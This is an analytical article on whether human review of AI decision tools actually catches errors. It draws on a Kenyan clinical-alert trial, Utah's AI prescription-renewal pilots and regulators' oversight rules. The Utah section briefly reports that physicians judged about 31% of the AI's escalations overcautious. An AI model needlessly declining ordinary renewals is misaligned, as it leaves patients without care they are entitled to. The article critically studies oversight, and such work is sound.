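Some clinicians in the control group had probably used the alerts during the rollout. If they remembered what they had learned, the difference between the groups would be smaller than in a trial of clinicians new to the tool.

The notes did improve. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis or the treatment plan were about 1.7 times as high in the AI group. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that the physicians didn't know whether the clinician had used AI.

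Specific decisions changed much less. Among patients with a fever whose antibiotic use the researchers checked, clinicians made the right decision for 42% in the AI group and 46% in the control group, which is not a significant difference. The trial also found no clear change in the treatment of high blood pressure. These groups were small, so the trial could have missed real improvements, but the results fit the worry that the tool improves notes more than care. Encouragingly, antibiotic spending was about 15 cents lower per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model.

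The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the trial did not reproduce the extra three minutes seen in the rollout. One likely reason is that the trial added no incentives to use the tool, whereas Penda had been pressing clinicians to clear their red alerts. The two studies may also have measured time differently.

### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

The raw figures slightly favour the control group, with an odds ratio of about 1.08, while the adjusted figure favours the AI group. This can happen when the groups are spread unevenly across clinics with different failure rates, as in this invented example.

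| | Patients with AI | Failures | Patients without AI | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 2,000 | 60 (3.0%) | 1,000 | 40 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 1,000 | 8 (0.8%) | 2,000 | 20 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 3,000 | 68 (2.3%) | 3,000 | 60 (2.0%) |

Patients do better with AI at each clinic, but worse overall, because most of the AI patients attend the clinic where failures are more common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Comparing patients within each clinic removes the distortion.

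The real trial was just as uneven, with 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group at the Zimmerman clinic, compared with 90 and 585 at the Pipeline clinic. If treatment fails more often at clinics like Zimmerman regardless of who provides it, the raw comparison is biased against the tool. Differences between clinicians could have the same effect, since one clinician with many high-risk patients can shift a group's average.

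The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, but it is still uncertain. The trial recorded only 196 failures among 103 clinicians, fewer than two each, which is very little data for separating the tool's effect from differences between clinics and clinicians. The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but the statistical model moves each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so this agreement is weaker evidence than the count suggests.

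NPR reported "a 23% decrease in treatment failures", adding that the decrease wasn't statistically significant. That figure comes from the adjusted odds ratio. Readers would reasonably assume that fewer treatments had failed in the AI group, but slightly more had. A clearer report would give both the raw and adjusted results and explain that the trial was inconclusive about whether the tool reduced failures.

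### One thousand red alerts

The expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. It rated 91.8% of them safe and appropriate (49.4% definitely, 42.4% mostly), 4.2% somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate, and the rest neutral. The panel then assessed whether the clinician had followed the advice and whether that response was justified. Agweyu and colleagues published the counts in a diagram.

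| Clinician's response | Safe advice | Neutral advice | Unsafe advice | Total | Response judged justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed fully | 180 | 6 | 9 | 195 (19.5%) | 180 (92%) |
| Followed partly | 532 | 25 | 16 | 573 (57.3%) | 86 (15%) |
| Not followed | 206 | 9 | 17 | 232 (23.2%) | 18 (8%) |
| Total | 918 | 40 | 42 | 1,000 | 284 (28.4%) |

The acceptance rate is 19.5% if only full acceptance counts, and 76.8% if partial acceptance counts too. Both are below the 91.8% of alerts that the panel considered safe and appropriate, and full acceptance alone would make the tool look much worse than the panel judged it to be.

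Clinicians here often declined good advice, which makes the system look worse than it is. In the acceptance formula, q was high but a was low. This is the opposite of the earlier examples, which showed that reviewers can make a system look better by accepting bad advice.

Acceptance also depended little on whether the advice was safe. Clinicians fully followed 20% of the safe alerts (180 of 918) and 21% of the unsafe ones (9 of 42). The gap was wider when partial acceptance was included, with clinicians following 78% of the safe alerts and 60% of the unsafe ones. These percentages are imprecise because there were only 42 unsafe alerts, but they give little reason to rely on clinicians to filter out bad advice.

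The panel judged 71.6% of the clinicians' responses unjustified. But one alert can contain several recommendations, and in 487 of those 716 responses the clinician had followed part of the advice. In an example from OpenAI, the tool flagged anaemia in a patient whom the clinician had diagnosed with tonsillitis. It suggested reconsidering the diagnosis, looking for the cause, considering further tests, and adding the anaemia to the treatment plan. The clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnoses, but the final record shows no new tests. Whether that response was good enough depends on what the tests would have cost the patient and whether they would have changed the treatment.

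Advice can also be safe and appropriate without being worth the time. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer who uses the tool, told NPR that its recommendations were rarely wrong but helpful only about half the time. She also credited it with prompting the check that revealed a baby's heart defect. Clinicians may have had good reasons for declining advice that they didn't write down, such as a patient refusing a test. The panel worked from the records, so it could have mistaken a missing explanation for a bad decision.

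The panel had also read the tool's advice before judging the clinician, so the advice may have influenced the panel's verdict. Experts could avoid this by deciding what the patient needed before seeing the alert.

The sample included only red alerts, so it can't show how many dangerous mistakes the tool missed. Clinicians fully or partly followed 768 alerts, but the sample doesn't show how many of those alerts changed what they did. In the trial, the tool was off for the control group. If it had run there in shadow mode, as it had a few weeks earlier, the researchers could have checked how often clinicians took the same steps without being told.

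## Rules and supervised pilots

Penda's clinicians made every decision themselves, so the clinics could study their tool without giving it any authority. Utah's state government is letting AI systems prescribe medicines under contracts that reduce physicians' review in stages. The contracts and early results show what one regulator accepts as grounds for giving a system more authority.

### Utah's two prescribing pilots

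Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can adjust how a rule applies to one company's AI product for a limited period. The agency that regulates the industry must also agree, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

The first prescribing pilot opened in January 2026. An AI service called Doctronic charges $4 to renew prescriptions that a clinician wrote for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle or label, and answers questions about side effects, allergies and other medicines. The AI then renews the prescription or passes the case to a physician. It can't start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances.

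The second pilot, which began in October 2026, goes further because the AI chooses the treatment. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that Nolla Health's system can write a patient's first prescription for acne, choosing from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

| Pilot | Physician approves before issue | Physician reviews afterwards | Later checks |
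|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, renewals | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |
| Nolla, new acne prescriptions | First 100 patients | Up to the 500th patient | A weekly sample |

The Doctronic figures come from the contract, published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the word "Draft" in the title, both sides signed it in October 2025. The contract has no shadow stage, so the pilot started in advisory mode.

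Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) and the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* both describe 250 renewals for each group of medicines. The contract lists 192 drugs in nine groups, so by that count physicians would have to approve at least 2,250 renewals instead of 250. The state may have changed the count after signing, since the contract allows written amendments. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second stage as a check of 10% of cases, but the contract requires physicians to review every case in that stage.

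The main evidence in Doctronic's proposal was a study of 500 urgent-care visits that the company's founders co-wrote. The AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Treatment plans can match even when diagnoses differ, because the same advice can apply to several illnesses. The study provides little evidence about renewals, a different task in which the main danger is overlooking a reason to stop a medicine the patient already takes.

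### What the thresholds can rule out

By the rule of three, even a perfect record at each threshold would leave room for a fair number of errors.

| Cases without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures per 10,000 prescriptions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla, before issue) | 3% | 300 |
| 250 (Doctronic, before issue) | 1.2% | 120 |
| 500 (Nolla, both stages) | 0.6% | 60 |
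| 1,250 (Doctronic, both stages) | 0.24% | 24 |

Whether these rates are tolerable depends on how much harm the errors could cause. A 3% rate of poor choices might be acceptable for creams whose usual side effect is sore skin. Doctronic's list also includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, for which an error rate of 1.2% would be alarming if the errors were serious.

The counts also combine very different drugs. If 250 patients were spread equally across all nine groups, each group would have about 28, and even with no failures among those 28, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%. Most patients will probably ask for common medicines, so the rarer groups would have even fewer cases. Counting 250 patients in each group is therefore much safer.

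The contract lists what Doctronic must measure before each stage, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but it sets no pass mark. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says the system must demonstrate "consistent safety" before the second stage, but it gives no figure either. Officials may have had no sensible baseline at the start, since clinics rarely measure how often their own doctors renew a medicine wrongly. But a regulator that sets the pass mark after seeing the results can choose one the system meets.

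The later sampling could easily miss a modest error rate. Suppose Doctronic issues 1,000 renewals a month and 1% are wrong. If physicians review 5% of them, they have a 61% chance of seeing no wrong renewals that month, even if they recognise every error they read. Over three months, the chance is still 22%. The state could improve these odds by sampling high-risk drugs more heavily.

### How 91% agreement became 97%

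Doctronic publicly reports 97% agreement with human doctors. According to Fierce Healthcare, this figure comes from the first five months, when the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician asked for more information instead, a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved in 97% of cases.

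A second opinion is a reasonable way to settle disagreements, but here it could only raise the agreement rate, because no second physician reviewed the 91% of renewals that the first had approved. This example shows what might have happened if both physicians had reviewed 100 recommended renewals and been equally strict.

| | Second physician approves | Second physician objects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
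| First physician approves | 85 | 6 | 91 |
| First physician objects | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Total | 91 | 9 | 100 |

At least one physician approves 97 of the renewals, but both approve only 85. The same reviews could therefore give an approval rate of 85%, 91% or 97%, depending on the rule. The lowest rate isn't necessarily the fairest, because some objections will be mistaken.

*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its medical board, notes that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This fits the example, where the physicians agree with each other on 88 cases. The finding suggests that many objections reflect differences between doctors, but it doesn't establish that the AI is as good as a doctor, because the two reviewers may have missed the same problems.

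Agreement was lower when the AI declined to renew. Physicians thought 69% of its clinical escalations were appropriate and the rest overcautious. If that 69% applies to all the requests it declined, overall agreement was about 85% (0.72 × 91% + 0.28 × 69%). The contract sensibly requires separate agreement rates for acceptances and denials, since a wrong renewal is usually more dangerous than an unnecessary referral.

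Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more medicines. On the same assumption, the AI escalates 280 of every 1,000 requests, 87 of them overcautiously and 193 appropriately. If looser settings also let through a tenth of the 193, they would add about 19 doubtful renewals. Both physicians object to about 22 of the 720 renewals the current system approves (3%), so the total would nearly double. After such a change, the state should restart the count of reviewed cases.

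Later figures are harder to interpret. Nonalgorithmic, citing an investigation by KUER and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project, reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January to September. That is under 26%, far below the 72% it recommended for renewal in the early data. The 72% figure may leave out patients who gave up or failed the identity check. Without a breakdown of the other 1,700 or so requests, outsiders can't tell how many the AI turned away for medical reasons.

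In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI over a safety concern. If physicians reviewed 600 renewals, the rate is 2.2% (95% confidence interval about 1.2% to 3.7%), and it would be higher if they reviewed fewer. The rule of three applies only when there are no failures, so it doesn't apply here, at least if a failure means a renewal that two physicians thought unsafe.

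Doctronic also reports no adverse events. But a physician had to approve each renewal during the first stage, so that record reflects the decisions of both the AI and the physician. It doesn't show what would have happened if the AI had issued the 13 disputed renewals alone. The contract requires Doctronic to report only the harm it becomes aware of, and a patient who goes to an emergency department with a bleed may never tell the company.

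About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that none of the reported disagreements rated worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". Doctronic supplied the risk analyses, using a published rating method. The office said it didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits because it planned to measure most of them in later stages.

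### Whether the physicians' review is independent

The physicians in the first stage reviewed decisions the AI had already made, so their approvals are an acceptance rate rather than an independent check. They also worked for Doctronic, which has a commercial interest in moving to the next stage. They objected to 9% of the recommendations, so they don't appear to have been careless, but Doctronic's interest is a good reason for an outside review.

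A larger problem is that the AI and the physician rely on much of the same information. The 97% figure measures whether renewal was appropriate given what the AI had gathered. If a patient forgets to mention failing kidneys, the physician may approve a renewal that looks sensible on the screen but is dangerous. Allegheny's hotline workers could catch faulty scores partly because they had another source of information.

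The AI checks a national prescription network for recent changes and asks patients whether they have had the right laboratory tests. But Nonalgorithmic quotes researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, who note that public materials don't show that the AI can see laboratory results or physicians' notes. Two drugs on the list, levothyroxine for thyroid disease and sacubitril-valsartan for heart failure, need blood tests for safe use.

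In May 2026 Utah considered making access to patients' health records a condition of the pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighs the benefits of access against the information clinicians normally have when they renew a prescription. The comparison is fair because a doctor at an urgent-care clinic may not have the full record either. The state's later slides list improved health-record requirements among the changes to the pilot.

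The state could make the physicians' review much more informative at little cost:

- For a random sample of requests, physicians could decide before seeing the AI's recommendation.
- For another sample, reviewers could see the patient's full medical record, with consent, to find out what the AI and the first physician had both missed.
- The company could plant unsuitable renewals for fictional patients, and its software could stop any that physicians approved from reaching a pharmacy.

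The planted cases matter most before the second stage. For example, if physicians catch only half of the unsuitable renewals and they flagged 13, there were about 26 in total.

By November 2026, ten volunteer clinicians had begun reviewing Doctronic's figures for the state, according to Nonalgorithmic. Volunteers can do this well if they see a random sample of approvals as well as the disputed cases.

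### The medical board's objections

Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot in April 2026. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires clinical reassessment, and that patients who keep renewing prescriptions without it may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board also objected that nobody had consulted it.

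The state refused, arguing mainly that a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot was already "operating safely at the standard of care". That argument addresses the concern about patients in the first stage, but not the board's objection to the later stages, when the AI would issue renewals before a physician saw them.

Officials also said that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and suggested many of its safeguards. Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that the program's five-member oversight board consisted of AI specialists, none of them doctors. The state has since set up a joint working group with the medical board, removed one drug from the list and started an independent evaluation. Criticism seems to have improved the pilot, although it would have been better for the state to hear it before January.

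The argument for continuing the pilot is that the existing system also fails people. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least some areas, and a patient who can't get an appointment may stop taking a medicine. A fair trial would count missed doses and delays as well as wrong renewals, and compare the results with those of similar patients at ordinary clinics. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), published in *JAMA Health Forum*, calls the pilot's safeguards meaningful.

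Utah is already extending the approach. In October it approved three new health pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). The state's slides mention about 40 further proposals and list possible long-term models, including structured clinical trials and a "digital residency" in which the state would monitor an AI much as hospitals supervise new doctors. Trials would provide better evidence than agreement rates because they measure patient outcomes.

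### What other regulators require

Most rules for AI in these industries are less specific than Utah's contracts. Some impose legal duties, while others are guidance or voluntary schemes.

| Regulator | Binding duties | Guidance or voluntary schemes |
|---|---|---|
| US bank regulators | Reporting suspicious activity on time, whatever software the bank uses | Testing and monitoring models |
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Requirements for software that counts as a medical device | How the FDA decides what counts, and how makers should test with users |
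| European Union | AI Act duties for high-risk systems, mostly from December 2027; data protection law already applies | Guidelines on interpreting the rules |
| UK Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | Existing duties to customers and senior managers' responsibilities | AI Live Testing |

SR 11-7, US bank regulators' old guidance, called for banks to track overrides and examine the reasons for them. It treated a high override rate as a sign that a model might need rebuilding, but it didn't treat a very low rate as a warning sign. The 2026 guidance still calls for testing but leaves out generative AI, so a bank that uses a language model to draft suspicious activity reports has to work out its own standard of evidence.

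Under a 2016 US law, some software that advises health professionals is exempt from FDA regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, the professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The law doesn't require the software's maker to measure whether they do so. The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026.

Doctronic deals directly with patients, so it would be hard to describe as advice to a professional once physicians stop approving its renewals. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. Utah's waiver covers only state rules, so the pilot also depends on the FDA not intervening.

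For software that does count as a device, the FDA comes closer to asking for evidence about reviewers. Makers of tools that mark suspicious areas on scans often have to compare readers' performance with and without the tool. Readers who follow the tool's mistakes will score lower when using it. The agency's guidance on human factors also recommends watching typical users perform critical tasks in a simulation. The results of these tests may not include how often users catch a wrong answer, but a maker could calculate it from the same data.

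The EU's AI Act sets the most detailed legal duties. Its high-risk list includes credit scoring, pricing life and health insurance, and deciding who gets public benefits. Article 9 requires providers to test these systems against measures and thresholds defined in advance, which Utah's contract with Doctronic lacks. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

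Article 60 of the EU AI Act covers real-world tests of a listed system before it goes on the market. The provider needs an approved plan, usually needs the informed consent of the people involved, and must ensure that the system's decisions can be reversed or disregarded. A test can last six months and be extended once for six more. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but amendments agreed that year postponed the main high-risk requirements to December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

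The Act names automation bias but doesn't set a minimum rate at which overseers must catch errors. An organisation could train its staff, give them an override button and document both without finding out whether they notice wrong answers.

The UK's FCA has taken a lighter approach. Under AI Live Testing, which began in 2025, selected firms try out AI in real markets with the regulator's support. The scheme is voluntary, and firms must still meet existing rules, including the duty to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. It does not set a number of cases that a system must handle without error before it is given more authority. This flexibility suits a scheme that covers very different products, but the FCA would help other firms by publishing failures as well as successes.

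The EU's rule on planted threats for airport screeners is still the clearest requirement to test reviewers. None of the banking, medical or general AI rules above requires regular tests with planted errors.

### Human review as a legal safeguard

The best argument for requiring human review is that it keeps someone responsible for the decision. A patient can complain about a named doctor, and a licensing board can discipline that doctor. A reviewer can also consider facts that the system could not record. Even a reviewer who misses many errors may catch the most dangerous ones. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged Utah's medical board to preserve physician oversight to protect patient safety.

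The opposing argument is that a review can satisfy the law without protecting anyone. In a 2022 paper, the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people often can't do what these policies expect of them. He warned that the policies can make faulty systems seem legitimate and shift blame to the staff who operate them. He proposed requiring agencies to show that oversight works before they rely on it.

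European data protection law partly addresses the problem by limiting significant decisions based solely on automated processing, and regulators have said that a token human check doesn't avoid the limit. In 2023 the EU's top court ruled that producing a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. UK law similarly refers to "meaningful human involvement". An acceptance rate near 100% should prompt questions under rules like these, but it can't show whether the human involvement was meaningful.

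Utah's contract with Doctronic shows that responsibility can weaken even when a doctor's name remains on the prescription. The state agreed not to discipline a provider who relies on the AI only by being the named prescriber and who has no direct contact with the patient. It also excused the company from the usual duty to give each patient a medical record. Injured patients can still sue, but the *JAMA Internal Medicine* researchers found that Doctronic's terms of service capped damages and required individual arbitration.

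The state seems to have learned from this. Nolla's contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids terms that limit the company's liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's output. If the company is clearly liable, patients don't have to depend on a doctor's signature for compensation. The contract also provides for outside auditors to receive de-identified patient data.

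Responsibility and error detection therefore need separate rules. A legislature can make a company or a named professional legally responsible, but it can't make reviewers notice mistakes by assigning responsibility. To address error detection, a regulator has to ask for the reviewers' error-detection rate and refuse to count their approvals as evidence of safety until it has that rate.
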